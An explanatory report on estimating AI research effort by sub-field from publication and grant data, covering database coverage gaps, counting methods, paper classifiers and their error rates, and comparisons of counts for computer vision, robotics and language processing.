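# Measuring AI research effort by sub-field from publications, citations and funding

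## What research effort is and how it is estimated

Research effort is the people, money and computing power that go into research on a subject in a given period. In artificial intelligence, the subject is often a sub-field such as computer vision, robotics or AI safety, whose boundaries depend on the study. Analysts cannot observe this effort directly, so they estimate it from countable proxies, usually papers, citations, grants and headcounts. Most of the methods come from bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications and the citations between them.

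Forecasters can use estimates of effort by sub-field to see where work is going and which problems get little of it. The estimates may also help predict progress, if sub-fields advance faster when more people work on them. How far this is true is an open question, and testing it requires a measure of effort.

### Where the idea came from

Some early forecasters extrapolated from how much AI had achieved per calendar year. Muehlhauser and Sinick (2014), in *How Big is the Field of Artificial Intelligence?*, a short study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that funding, computing power and quality-weighted researcher-years are more relevant inputs than calendar years. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, went further, proposing models of progress with research effort, hardware and data as explicit variables. Studies of clean energy had already used funding to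 approximate effort. Brundage listed "a rich map of current research efforts across AI" among the empirical work still to do. Analysts would build this map from bibliometrics and funding trends, then use it to extrapolate progress in each sub-field.

In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020; published in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* in September 2021), Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues asked experts which forecasting questions and methods deserved priority. They used the Delphi technique, in which participants answer, see a summary of the group's answers and then score the options. Fifteen of 32 invited experts took part, and twelve completed the scoring. Bibliometrics and related data-mining methods scored 3.67 out of 5 for importance and 4.0 for feasibility, barely above the averages for all methods (3.64 and 3.88) and below simple trend extrapolation (4.07 and 4.4). Only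 six people rated the importance of bibliometrics, and they disagreed widely, so this was a weak endorsement at best. Gruetzemacher and colleagues still called for publication-based indicators that could feed statistical models of progress.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked AI researchers how much slower progress would have been if only half as much of a given input had been available over the previous decade. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress the most, and that halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it the least, though still substantially. An unexpectedly large number answered 0% or 100%, which suggests that some misread the question. The ranking is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that a sub-field with twice the researchers will progress twice as fast.

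### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

People, money and computing power are inputs to research. Papers, patents and released code are its outputs, and better AI systems are the outcome that forecasters ultimately care about. The three do not always rise together. A laboratory may double its staff and publish less, and a sub-field may produce thousands of papers while its best systems hardly improve. Many outputs also appear to be little used. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual compendium of AI statistics, counted about 5.6 million AI projects on the software platform GitHub in 2025, but only 206,880 had at least ten "stars", the bookmarks that users give to projects they like.

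Inputs are also hard to add up. A budget covers both salaries and computing, so adding it to a headcount counts some of the effort twice. Brundage noted that faster hardware lets researchers run more experiments in the same time, so headcount alone is misleading when each researcher has more computing power than before. Most studies use only one input, or skip inputs and start from papers because papers are public.

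### Four factors behind every paper count

Reasoning backwards from papers to effort means passing through three other quantities:

papers counted = effort × papers written per unit of effort × share published × share the search captures

Suppose a sub-field has 1,000 full-time equivalent researchers (FTEs), where two people who each work half-time on research count as one FTE. Each FTE writes two papers a year, 80% of the papers are published, and a database search finds 70% of those. The search then returns 1,000 × 2 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 1,120 papers. If it returns 1,232 the next year, a rise of 10%, the sub-field may have grown to 1,100 FTEs. But the count would rise by the same amount if the original 1,000 FTEs wrote 2.2 papers each, if 88% of their papers were published, or if the search found 77% of the published papers.

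The equation is true by definition. In logarithms the product becomes a sum, so the growth rates add:

growth in papers counted = growth in effort + growth in papers per unit of effort + growth in share published + growth in share captured

This is exact for logarithmic growth rates and approximately right for small percentages. Stanford HAI put English-language AI publications at about 102,000 in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024, which is logarithmic growth of 8.4% a year. If, for illustration, papers per researcher rose by 3% a year, coverage rose by 2%, and growing secrecy lowered the share published by 1%, effort would have grown by 4.4% a year, about half as fast as publications. If instead papers per researcher and coverage were flat and the share published fell by 3% a year, effort would have grown by 11.4% a year.

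The last factor also includes the effect of mistakes by the classifier, the program that decides from a paper's title and abstract whether it belongs to the sub-field. Enough false matches can push the factor above one. The factor can also change abruptly when the data sources change. In 2025 the Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project, dropped one commercial database from its merged collection of papers. According to its *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, about 7% of the publications disappeared, even though research had not shrunk.

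### The databases and their gaps

Analysts of AI research draw mainly on seven kinds of source.

- OpenAlex is a free catalogue. It relies heavily on Crossref, a registry where publishers deposit records of their papers, and on a discontinued Microsoft database. Borrego and Urbano (2025), in *OpenAlex*, found 271.3 million works in it, 40% of them without an abstract and 64% without references.
- Scopus is a curated database that belongs to the publisher Elsevier. It requires an English title and abstract, so it undercounts countries such as China and Japan, as the National Science Board's *Discovery* (2025), an official US report on research output, acknowledges.
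- Web of Science, from the company Clarivate, descends from the first citation index of 1963 and has been weak on conferences. For highly cited engineering and computer science documents of 2006, *Coverage of highly-cited documents in Google Scholar, Web of Science, and Scopus* (2018) gives 11.6% missing from Web of Science and 2.5% missing from Scopus.
- Dimensions covers more journals than either, according to research that *The open access coverage of OpenAlex, Scopus and Web of Science* (2024) reviews. It leans on digital object identifiers, the permanent codes that publishers register for documents, and many computer science conference and workshop papers have none.
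- arXiv is a free server for preprints, papers that authors post without waiting for peer review. It lacks whatever authors choose not to post. In 2017 it held 23% of the papers from top computer science conferences, by an earlier count that appears in *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (2023).
- Conference proceedings are the best record of machine learning, where conferences carry more weight than journals, but they leave out everything that appears elsewhere. When Pecher et al. (2023), in *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, looked for papers from the leading machine learning conferences, they found only a fraction of them in Scopus and two publishers' libraries, and searched the proceedings directly.
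- Grant databases list public awards with dates and amounts. They omit company budgets and much private giving.

Some of these gaps affect AI more than the overall percentages suggest. Borrego and Urbano cite a check of Crossref for 2023 and 2024 in which neither Elsevier nor IEEE, an engineering society that publishes many robotics and computer vision proceedings, had deposited any abstracts. The classifier behind the AI Index uses titles and abstracts from OpenAlex, so when an abstract is missing it uses only the title. OpenAlex also counts some works as articles when it shouldn't. It lists 1,301 of the 1,751 works with "new editor in chief" in the title as articles.

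Missing papers distort a growth rate only if the share missing changes from year to year. Miura (2025), writing on the OpenAlex user forum, estimated that about 24% of arXiv's computer science papers were missing from the catalogue, mostly from 2007 to 2021. He suspected the reason was that arXiv began to assign digital object identifiers only in 2022. This is one user's calculation, but a gap concentrated in earlier years would make growth look faster than it was. If a catalogue lacked a third of the earlier papers and none of the later ones, its count would rise by half even if the number of papers published stayed the same.

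Choice of venue matters for the same reason. According to the AI Index, conferences carried 36.6% of AI publications in 2013 and 23.8% in 2024, which works out to roughly 37,000 and 61,000 papers. An analyst who counted only conference papers would report growth of about 65%, while all AI publications grew by about 150%. Merging databases partly helps. In a comparison cited by the National Science Board, Scopus held 27 million documents and Web of Science held 23 million, with only 18 million in common. But merging cannot recover work that never became public, and the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* warns that its collection of over 280 million articles still lacks many papers from China-based journals.

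### Whole and fractional counting

Suppose two researchers in the United States and one in France write a paper together. Under whole counting (also called full counting), each country gets one credit, so the paper adds two to the world total. Under fractional counting, the United States gets two thirds of a credit and France one third. The same choice arises for authors, who each get either one credit or a third of a credit, and for sub-fields. A paper about a robot that recognises objects may count as one paper in both robotics and computer vision, or as half a paper in each.

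Marianne Gauffriau's review, *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970-2018* (2020), refers to a sample of 99 bibliometric studies, in two thirds of which the counting method could affect the results. Many studies never justify their choice of method. Ludo Waltman's *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) reports the standard complaint against whole counting, which is that the parts add up to more than the whole. Muehlhauser and Sinick found what looks like an extreme case. The organisations that a Microsoft database listed under AI and three neighbouring subjects added up to 192% of the number it listed for all of computer science. They called the high ratio a puzzle and suggested differences in culture or record-keeping as possible explanations. Whole counting alone can produce a figure above 100%, because a university active in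 all four subjects is counted four times.

*Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method* (Waltman and van Eck, 2015) favours fractional counting for many purposes, partly because whole counting gives collaborators an unfair advantage. The National Science Board uses fractional counts for each country's output and whole counts for international collaboration, where the question is who took part. Fractional counting is the safer default for estimating effort, since its credits sum to the number of papers, but the way it divides credit is still a convention. One author of a three-author paper may have done nearly all the work, and the paper may or may not have taken three times the labour of a single-author paper.

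### Raw counts and publication share

Publication share is the number of papers on a subject divided by the total number of papers in the same database or set of venues that year. There were 258,000 AI publications in 2024, 6.3% more than in 2023, and they made up 40.9% of all computer science publications in OpenAlex. Share reflects how a research community divides its attention more closely than the raw count does, and it can fall while the count rises.

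Shares are less sensitive than counts to some database errors. Muehlhauser and Sinick explain in a footnote that if a database overstates or understates AI and computer science by similar factors, much of the error cancels when the AI count is divided by the computer science count. The growth of a share is the growth of the subject's count minus the growth of the total. Among the four factors, changes in productivity, publishing habits or coverage therefore cancel if they affect both equally. The 7% loss at the Emerging Technology Observatory was fairly even across fields, so it barely changed shares. Changes specific to the subject do not cancel. If companies stopped publishing on language models but kept publishing on vision, the language share would fall even if every researcher were still at work.

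A share also understates growth once the subject is a large part of the total. If AI's share were 40.9% and the number of AI papers grew by 10% while the number of other computer science papers stayed the same, AI's share would rise to only 43.2%, a relative increase of under 6%.

Different proxies can also give different shares. Muehlhauser and Sinick estimated AI's share of computer science at about 10% from publications between 2005 and 2010, 16% from authors, and 9% from the National Science Foundation's computing grants in 2011. The grant figure depended on a guess that three programmes split their budget equally, and it left out military agencies and companies. Adding computer vision, language and pattern recognition to AI raised the publication figure to about 20%. Comparing any of these figures with the 40.9% for 2024 would not show a trend, because both the database and what counts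 as AI have changed.

### Delays between grant, work, paper and citation

Grant data record research effort before the work is done, papers record it afterwards, and citations later still. For example, an agency might award a grant in 2022 that pays a doctoral student until 2026. The student's first preprint might appear in 2023 and the conference version in 2024. Databases might add the record some months later, and most of the citations would come after that.

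Indexing adds a further delay. The Emerging Technology Observatory treats the latest two years of its data as possibly incomplete, and the AI Index for 2026 ends its publication series at 2024. Stanford HAI cautions that even in that series, the falling share of conference papers may partly reflect preprints that databases have not yet matched to a conference. An apparent slowdown in the final year of any such series may therefore be partly due to incomplete indexing.

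When effort grows at a steady rate, a constant delay in the data doesn't change the measured growth rate, but it does make the measured level out of date. At 8.4% growth a year, a count that lags by two years reflects effort about 15% below the present level. The delay is more of a problem when researchers move quickly into a new topic, because paper counts continue to reflect the old distribution of effort for a year or more, and citation data take even longer to catch up.

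## How papers are sorted into sub-fields

Anyone who wants to count robotics papers must first decide which papers are about robotics. Analysts do this with keyword searches, authors' own labels, lists of conferences, database labels, trained classifiers and, most recently, large language models. All of these methods make mistakes, which two numbers describe. Precision is the fraction of flagged papers that belong to the sub-field, and recall is the fraction of the sub-field's papers that the method flags. Together they determine the count:

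papers flagged = true number of papers × recall ÷ precision

A search with 60% recall and 80% precision returns 75% as many papers as the sub-field contains. If precision and recall are equal, the total is correct even if some of the papers counted belong to other sub-fields.

### Keyword searches

A keyword search counts every paper whose title, abstract or keywords contain a term from a list. It is cheap and easy to repeat, but the result depends heavily on the list. Liu, Shapira and Yue (2021), in *Tracking developments in artificial intelligence research*, built one for AI papers in Web of Science. They started from 8,604 computing papers that mention "artificial intelligence" and 32,640 records from 19 specialist journals, and drew 214 candidate terms from the most frequent keywords. Ten of these became the core query: "artificial intelligence" itself and nine terms that often appear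 alongside it, such as "machine learning" and "neural net". They then calculated a hit ratio for each of the other 204:

hit ratio = papers matching both the term and the core query ÷ all papers matching the term

Liu and colleagues included terms at 70% or above and excluded those at 30% or below. For each of the 84 terms in between, they read 25 random abstracts that matched the term but not the core query, and generally kept the term if more than half were about AI. They kept "multiple kernel learning", for which all 25 abstracts were about AI, and dropped "adaptive learning", for which 12 were. The final search also includes everything in Web of Science's own AI category.

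The search left out terms with low hit ratios, including "computer vision" (29%) and "speech recognition" (20%). It also left out "AI", which had a hit ratio of about 17% because the letters also stand for artificial insemination and avian influenza. The search can still find papers on computer vision or speech recognition if they mention neural networks, for example, but it favours work that uses the core vocabulary. It is therefore better suited to counting AI papers as a whole than to comparing sub-fields.

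Liu and colleagues also ran four published search strategies on the same set of articles, from 2010 to May 2020. Searching only for the phrase "artificial intelligence" returned 13,310 articles, a second strategy returned 57,993, their own returned 337,174, and one from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) returned 532,314. The largest count was 40 times the smallest, although all four strategies were meant to find AI research. The WIPO strategy included the terms "logistic regression", "hidden Markov model" and "fuzzy logic", which together matched 195,477 articles, many of them in medicine and public health with little connection to AI.

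### Labels from authors, conferences and databases

On arXiv, authors choose one or more subject categories for their papers, and volunteer moderators review the choice. These labels come from people who know the work, and they adapt to new ideas without anyone having to revise a list. But the labels can mislead newcomers, because arXiv's "Artificial Intelligence" category excludes vision, language, robotics, machine learning and multi-agent systems, which have their own categories. *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text* (Dunham, Melot and Murdick, 2020) combined all six to cover the whole field. Between 2010 and 2019, 85,670 papers had one of the six as their primary category, and 107,380 had at least one as a primary or secondary category. Including secondary categories raised "Artificial Intelligence" from 32% to 57% of the size of computer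 vision. A category can also grow just because more researchers start posting on arXiv.

Conference lists sort papers by where they appeared. CSRankings, a ranking of computer science departments, groups selective conferences by area, so a vision paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS counts as machine learning. According to CSRankings' *FAQ*, an area qualifies only if at least 50 leading US research universities have published at its top conferences in the past ten years, so a young sub-field may not appear. The lists also change. An older copy of CSRankings lists three conferences under machine learning and data mining and omits ICLR, which the July 2026 version includes. Adding a large conference raises the paper count without any new research. The site also puts robotics under "interdisciplinary areas", so its AI total excludes robotics.

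Not every paper at an AI conference is about AI. The test set in *Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023) consists of papers from 13 top AI conferences in CSRankings. It includes a 2013 study of Silk Road, an anonymous online marketplace.

Databases supply their own topic labels. Web of Science labels whole journals. Microsoft's discontinued database and the Emerging Technology Observatory label individual papers by comparing their text with Wikipedia's text about each field. A program converts both texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar when the texts are similar, and gives each paper its three closest fields, even when the match is weak. The Observatory's version goes down to 706 narrow topics, such as machine translation. In *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024) warn that the top label may not indicate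 the same degree of relevance in every field. In the test by Schoeberl and colleagues, the labels "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" captured only 44% of the top-conference papers, perhaps partly because vision and language papers were assigned to more specific fields.

### The SciBERT classifiers

Dunham and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used arXiv's labels to classify papers that had never been on arXiv. They took the 1,060,321 arXiv papers from 2010 to 2019 and set aside 10% for development and another 10% for testing. SciBERT, a language model pre-trained on scientific text, converted each paper's title and abstract into an embedding. A classifier learned to predict from the embedding whether the authors had chosen a given category. One model identified papers in any of the six AI categories, and three others each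 identified papers in a single sub-field.

| Method, tested on arXiv papers | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| SciBERT, all six AI categories | 83% | 85% |
| SciBERT, language processing | 86% | 86% |
| SciBERT, computer vision | 87% | 81% |
| SciBERT, robotics | 78% | 73% |
| List of 100 keywords, all six categories | 76% | 43% |

The formula above implies that the vision and robotics models would each undercount arXiv papers by 6% or 7%, while the language model's total would be about right.

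Dunham and colleagues then ran the models on 38.6 million English-language papers from three large databases. These papers had no author labels to check against, so the team compared the results with Microsoft's topic labels. The robotics model flagged 71% of the papers that Microsoft labelled robotics and 17% of those it labelled simulation. These results are plausible, but the comparison is a weak test because Microsoft's labels also came from an algorithm. The team left out medicine, chemistry and most of the social sciences, where arXiv has few examples for the models to learn from.

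Because a separate model assigns each sub-field label, a paper can have several labels, and it counts in full toward each sub-field's total. In one group of papers on visual navigation, CSET found that 53% were robotics papers, 52% vision papers and 23% language papers. CSET names such a group after its most common sub-field if that sub-field reaches 25%, so it named this group "robotics", which was one percentage point ahead of vision.

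CSET has since replaced SciBERT with SPECTER, a model also trained on citations between papers. Schoeberl and colleagues compared a SPECTER classifier with three other methods, including one that labels whole clusters of papers linked by citations.

| Method | Precision on arXiv | Recall on arXiv | Recall on top AI conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| Database topic labels | 80% | 64% | 44% |
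| Citation clusters | 89% | 72% | 76% |
| Classifier trained on arXiv | 89% | 87% | 81% |

The comparison gives the arXiv classifier an advantage, because it learned from arXiv's own labels and its training data included many of the conference papers. On CSET's full collection, which has no correct labels to check against, the four methods together flagged about 5 million papers, but all four agreed on only 595,000. China's share of AI papers ranged from 35% to 44% depending on the method.

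Trained classifiers can do well outside arXiv too. *An ensemble approach for research article classification* reports that a system combining SciBERT with other methods reached 97% recall and 92% precision on hand-labelled Web of Science papers. Very small sub-fields are harder to classify because they provide few training examples. In *Classifying Scientific Publications with BERT* (2021), a simple linear classifier outscored SciBERT, 0.81 to 0.70, on a measure of precision and recall combined, for a category with only 140 articles.

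### Large language models

A large language model can apply a written definition to each abstract without thousands of training examples. *AI on AI* (Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham, 2024) tested this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long superseded. With a bare instruction, GPT-3.5's labels matched the arXiv categories for 76% to 79% of papers. Agreement rose to about 92% when the prompt added that some papers might belong to other technical fields and told the model to use the label "AI" only when confident. GPT-4 scored between 91% and 94% with every prompt. These figures are less impressive than they look, because in a collection where 16% of papers are about AI, a program that always answers "no" is right 84% of the time. GPT-4 also recognised 99% of machine learning papers but only 84% of robotics papers, which would bias a comparison between the two fields.

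For papers about large language models, the Observatory used Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model. It prompted the model first for a one-sentence summary of the paper, then for a label based on the summary. Aiken and colleagues measured 88% precision and 100% recall on a hand-labelled sample. However, the Observatory ran this step only on papers that its AI classifier had already flagged. If the classifier missed 13% of the relevant papers, the language model could not recover them.

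In *When AI Meets Science*, Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026) set out to find papers that use AI as a research method rather than merely discuss it. They used a small language model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to extract the sentences about methods from the abstracts of 227 million works, list the methods and label each as AI or not. Human coders who did the same task on 911 abstracts agreed only 75% of the time, so part of any measured error is disagreement about what counts as AI. Abstracts also leave a lot out. Among some 348,000 articles in *PLOS ONE*, 2.1% were identified as using AI from their abstracts and 7.6% from their full texts, although nobody checked the full-text results for false positives.

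### Counting a rare sub-field

Most sub-fields are a small part of any large database, so a classifier that looks accurate can still give a poor estimate of their size. Suppose that 2% of 100,000 papers belong to a sub-field, and that a classifier flags 80% of those papers (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of the rest (its false-positive rate). It flags 1,600 of the 2,000 papers that belong and 980 of the 98,000 that do not. The measured share is therefore 2.58% instead of 2%, and only 62% of the flagged papers belong to the sub-field.

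Measured growth is also wrong. If the true share had been 1% a few years earlier, the classifier would have flagged 800 papers correctly and 990 wrongly, for a measured share of 1.79%. The true share would have doubled since then, but the measured share would have grown only by a factor of 1.44, because the number of false positives would barely have changed.

In general, the measured share is

measured share = recall × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

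and solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (measured share − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

For the later year, the corrected share is (0.0258 − 0.01) ÷ (0.80 − 0.01) = 0.02, which matches the true share. The result is sensitive to the false-positive rate. If an analyst assumed a rate of 0.8% instead of 1%, the corrected share would be 2.25%.

A classifier's precision depends on how common AI papers are in the test set, as two classifiers from Toney-Wails and colleagues illustrate. One had 89% precision on a set in which 16% of papers were about AI, and the other had 70% precision on a set in which only 2.4% were. The reported figures imply false-positive rates of about 2% and 1%. The second classifier wrongly flagged a smaller share of irrelevant papers, but its precision was lower because AI papers were rarer. The two sets were labelled in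 different ways, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but it shows why precision on arXiv does not carry over to a database of all science.

Recall and the false-positive rate have to come from papers that people have labelled by hand, drawn from the same database and years as the count. A simple random sample is inefficient, since 1,000 papers would include only about 20 true ones. It is better to sample flagged and unflagged papers separately and weight the results:

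true share = flagged share × fraction of flagged sample that belongs + unflagged share × fraction of unflagged sample that belongs

In the example, about four of every 1,000 unflagged papers belong to the sub-field. If a sample of 1,000 unflagged papers contains four, the true rate could be anywhere from about one to ten per 1,000. The sub-field's share of all papers could then be anywhere from roughly 1.7% to 2.6%, even if the precision is known exactly. Researchers in the pilot by Castro-Torres and colleagues needed about 33 seconds per abstract, so one person would need about nine hours to label 1,000.

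A classifier's measured recall depends on how the test sample is weighted. Castro-Torres and colleagues drew roughly equal numbers of abstracts that their model had labelled as using AI methods, other methods and no methods, and reported 86% precision and 98% recall for the AI label. If those figures are unweighted, they imply that about 0.9% of the papers not labelled as AI did use AI methods. In a literature where the model labels 5% of papers as AI, that share would lower recall to about 83%.

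### Drift

Even a carefully checked method can go out of date as researchers change their vocabulary. CSET's list of 100 keywords, which dates from early 2019, matched 49% of arXiv's AI papers from 2019 but only 27% of those from 2010. Its precision was also lower for 2010 (50%, compared with 80% for 2019), and the extra false matches partly made up for the missed papers. The list's count would therefore have risen about 28-fold, compared with a 25-fold rise in AI papers by arXiv's labels. Removing the false matches by hand would have made the trend less accurate, because the correct matches alone rose about 45-fold.

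A fixed list can also miss new work. The terms that Liu and colleagues chose in 2020 do not include "large language model" or "transformer", the neural network design behind most such models. As authors replace "natural language processing" with "large language model", the search could show a decline in language research during a boom. A search for "large language model" alone would make the subject seem to begin around 2020, although researchers had been building language models for decades. The Observatory reduces this problem by applying its label to papers from 2010 onwards based on what they describe, whether or not they use the phrase.

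Topics also merge. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, tracked deep learning across arXiv categories up to 2017 and found that fields adopted it in roughly the order the AI researcher Andrew Ng had described: speech recognition, then vision, then language and robotics. Computer vision researchers have since begun using language models. Suppose 300 of 1,000 vision papers a year begin to use them. If each paper can have only one label, and these 300 are labelled as language processing, vision appears to shrink by 30%. If labels can overlap, vision stays level and language gains 300 papers. Either change can appear even if the same people are working on the same problems.

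Authors also change what they put in their abstracts over time. In the *PLOS ONE* articles, the share using AI rose from 5.6% in the years up to 2019 to 12.4% in 2020–2024 when measured from full texts, and from 1.1% to 4.6% when measured from abstracts. The first is a 2.2-fold rise and the second a 4.2-fold rise, though Castro-Torres and colleagues call the two trends consistent since both go up. They suggest that authors now describe AI methods in more standard terms, which makes the methods easier to detect in an abstract.

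Retraining a classifier on recent labels keeps it current but also changes the definition it applies. An analyst who counts older papers with one version and newer papers with the next may mistake the change of version for a change in research. Using one version for every year avoids this problem, but its accuracy may still vary between years. The SciBERT model for all of AI had about 64% precision and 63% recall on papers from 2010, compared with 87% and 89% on those from 2019, largely because most of its training papers were recent. Dunham and colleagues recommend comparing a single model with separate models for each period before relying on a trend. Hand-labelling samples from each period using one written definition would also show how much of the trend comes from the classifier.

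## What publication counts show about the main sub-fields

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) produces the broadest counts of AI papers by sub-field. It sorts its merged collection of papers using classifiers trained on arXiv's labels. According to Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026), which republishes some of the results, the data include journal articles, conference papers, working papers and preprints with an English title or abstract.

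ETO's *The state of global AI research* reports about 1.2 million AI articles from 2017 to 2022. The current edition of ETO's *Research Almanac*, updated in August 2026, covers 2019 to 2024. The world totals in the last two columns below are estimated from its country tables. For example, China had 201,008 articles on computer vision, or 35% of the world total, so the world total is about 570,000.

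| Sub-field | Articles, 2017–2022 | Share of AI | Growth, 2017–2022 | Articles, 2019–2024 (implied) | Share of AI (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 400,000 | 32% | 121% | 570,000 | 31% |
| Robotics | 185,000 | 15% | 54% | 250,000 | 13–14% |
| Language processing | 135,000 | 11% | 104% | 195,000 | 10–11% |
| All AI | 1.2 million | – | 121% | 1.85 million | – |

ETO dropped one of its databases between the two releases, so the difference between the article columns doesn't only reflect growth. The shares are safer to compare, and they barely changed except in robotics. The three sub-fields that analysts most often track make up at most about 55% of AI articles, and less if some articles belong to two of them.

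In all eight countries for which ETO lists figures for both, research on language processing grew more slowly between 2019 and 2024 than AI research as a whole. In the United States it grew by 17%, against 35% for AI. Yet ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports more than 130,000 articles on large language models over the same years, and growth of 886%. The most likely explanation is that ETO assigns the two labels separately, so an article that uses a language model to summarise medical records may count toward language models but not toward language processing. The language processing count is therefore not a reliable measure of how much work goes into language models.

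### More papers, smaller share

Between 2017 and 2022, the number of robotics articles rose by 54%, but the number of AI articles rose by 121%, so robotics' share of AI articles fell by 30% (1.54 ÷ 2.21 = 0.70). If both series grew at steady rates, robotics went from roughly 25,000 articles a year to 38,000, and its share fell from about 19% to 13%. Computer vision grew at the same rate as AI overall, so its share did not change.

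Robotics has probably kept losing share since then. ETO's tables for robotics and for all of AI list the same ten countries, and in every one of them robotics articles grew more slowly than AI articles overall between 2019 and 2024. Robotics grew by 86% in China, compared with 119% for AI, and by 80% in India, compared with 212%. In Canada, robotics shrank by 1% while AI grew by 43%. These country figures leave out articles with no recorded affiliation, but that probably doesn't explain a difference that appears in all ten countries.

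### The AI Index's topics

Stanford HAI divides the 258,000 AI publications it counted for 2024 by topic. The 2023 figures below come from the previous edition of the AI Index, as reproduced in *AI Driving Tech Research Leadership and Innovation* (2025), a chart digest from the bank MUFG.

| Topic | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 184,000 | 195,890 |
| Computer vision | 115,000 | 118,490 |
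| Pattern recognition | 63,000 | 59,050 |
| Language processing | 41,000 | 52,990 |
| Generative AI | 13,000 | 34,210 |
| Knowledge-based systems | 22,000 | 20,590 |
| Evolutionary computation | 17,000 | 17,460 |
| Multi-agent systems | 11,000 | 13,970 |
| Logic and reasoning | 12,000 | 11,500 |
| Robotics | 5,000 | 5,010 |

The two editions may differ in their underlying data, so changes of a few per cent mean little. The increases in generative AI (2.6-fold) and language processing (29%) are too large to dismiss, though a revised classifier could explain part of them.

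Stanford HAI also reports shares of 37% for machine learning, 22.4% for computer vision and 10% for language processing. These are shares of topic labels, not of publications, and one publication can have several labels. The ten topics add up to about 529,000 labels, or roughly two per publication. As a share of publications, machine learning comes to about 76%, computer vision to 46% and language processing to 21%. The AI Index therefore finds relatively more vision research than ETO, whose figure is 31%, although comparing that figure with the 22.4% would suggest the opposite.

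The two sources differ most on robotics. ETO's total works out to more than 40,000 robotics articles a year, at least eight times the AI Index's figure. ETO finds more research on robotics than on language, while robotics ranks last in the AI Index, with a tenth as many publications as language. One likely reason is that the AI Index counts only computer science publications, and a lot of robotics research appears in engineering journals and conferences. The IEEE abstracts missing from OpenAlex may also lower the AI Index's count.

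### Counts from the top conferences

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, counted only papers at selective conferences. They took 13 conferences in five sub-fields from CSRankings and collected 106,622 full-length papers from 2000 to mid-2024:

- computer vision (CVPR, ECCV, ICCV): 28,934
- general AI (AAAI, IJCAI): 24,248
- machine learning (ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS): 23,135
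- the web and information retrieval (SIGIR, WWW): 23,025
- language processing (ACL, EMNLP, NAACL): 7,280

Robotics is absent because CSRankings does not place it under AI.

The language figure looks too low, at about 300 papers a year from three large conferences. Li and colleagues found papers through their digital object identifiers, which many conference papers lack, and they dropped short papers. Either step could have removed a lot of language research. The web figure may be too high, since it counts an entire volume of SIGIR proceedings as a paper. So these totals are a weak guide to the relative size of the five sub-fields.

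Li and colleagues also measured the average number of authors per paper, which bears more directly on effort. It rose from 2.5 in 2000–2004 to 4.5 in 2020–2024 in general AI, and from 3.1 to 5.1 in web research, which had the largest teams throughout. Team size varies much less between sub-fields than it has changed over time within each one. Paper counts may therefore be fairly good for comparing sub-fields but miss part of the growth in the number of people involved.

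The other measure, the share of papers with at least one author from industry, varies widely between sub-fields. It stayed between 40% and 60% in web research, peaking at 54.9% in 2010–2014, and around 25% in general AI. In machine learning it fell to 11.4% in 2020–2024. Li and colleagues suggest that companies moved their collaborations toward large language models and built up their own research teams.

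Missing data could explain the drop equally well. Li and colleagues identified industry authors by searching affiliations for 171 keywords, so a paper with no recorded affiliation counts as having no industry author. Their list of highly cited papers gives no first-author affiliation for BERT, a Google language model, or PyTorch, a Facebook software library. They list Google as a collaborator on 808 language papers but only 348 machine learning papers, although they collected three times as many papers on machine learning. International collaboration in machine learning also fell sharply in the same years, as it would if affiliations were missing. The keywords can also cause the opposite error. They include "tech" and "inc", so unless the search required whole words, it would have classed the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Princeton as companies.

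### Why the rankings disagree

All three sources include far more papers on computer vision than on language processing, but the ratio varies. It is about 2.9 to 1 in ETO's data, 2.2 to 1 in the AI Index and 4 to 1 at the top conferences. The ratios differ mainly because the sources cover different publications. For 2024, the AI Index includes about 124,000 journal articles, 63,000 preprints and other repository papers, and 62,000 conference papers. The 13 top conferences that Li and colleagues counted published less than half as many papers in 24 years as the AI Index includes for 2024 alone.

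Journals and conferences also differ in the subjects they cover. Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, analysed 494,311 papers from 41 conferences and 139 journals between 1990 and 2021. Journal articles were more likely to be about fuzzy logic and expert systems, and conference papers about robotics and deep learning, so a count that includes journals gives more weight to older methods. As in the AI Index, conferences grew more slowly, with annual output rising 8-fold over the period, compared with 18-fold for journals.

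Much of the research outside the top conferences applies AI to some other field. ETO counts nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine between 2019 and 2024, about 10% of all AI research, and their number grew by 213%. The State Grid Corporation of China, an electricity company, ranks ahead of Meta and Nvidia on ETO's list of the most prolific companies, with 1,834 AI articles. State Grid's articles averaged about 10 citations each, compared with 112 for Meta's. Whether to count such articles depends on the question. They show that people are working with AI, but a forecaster estimating how fast computer vision methods will improve might reasonably leave out most papers that apply existing methods to power lines.

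The restriction to English affects some sub-fields more than others. China accounts for 35% of the computer vision articles in ETO's data, 26% of those on robotics and 18% of those on language processing. If Chinese-language research has a similar mix, leaving it out lowers the vision count the most.

Another problem with conference counts is that they depend on how many papers organisers accept, as well as on the amount of research. A rejected paper may appear later at another conference, in a journal or on arXiv. Counts also depend on which conferences are held each year, and Li and colleagues' count for general AI dipped in 2012 because IJCAI did not take place.

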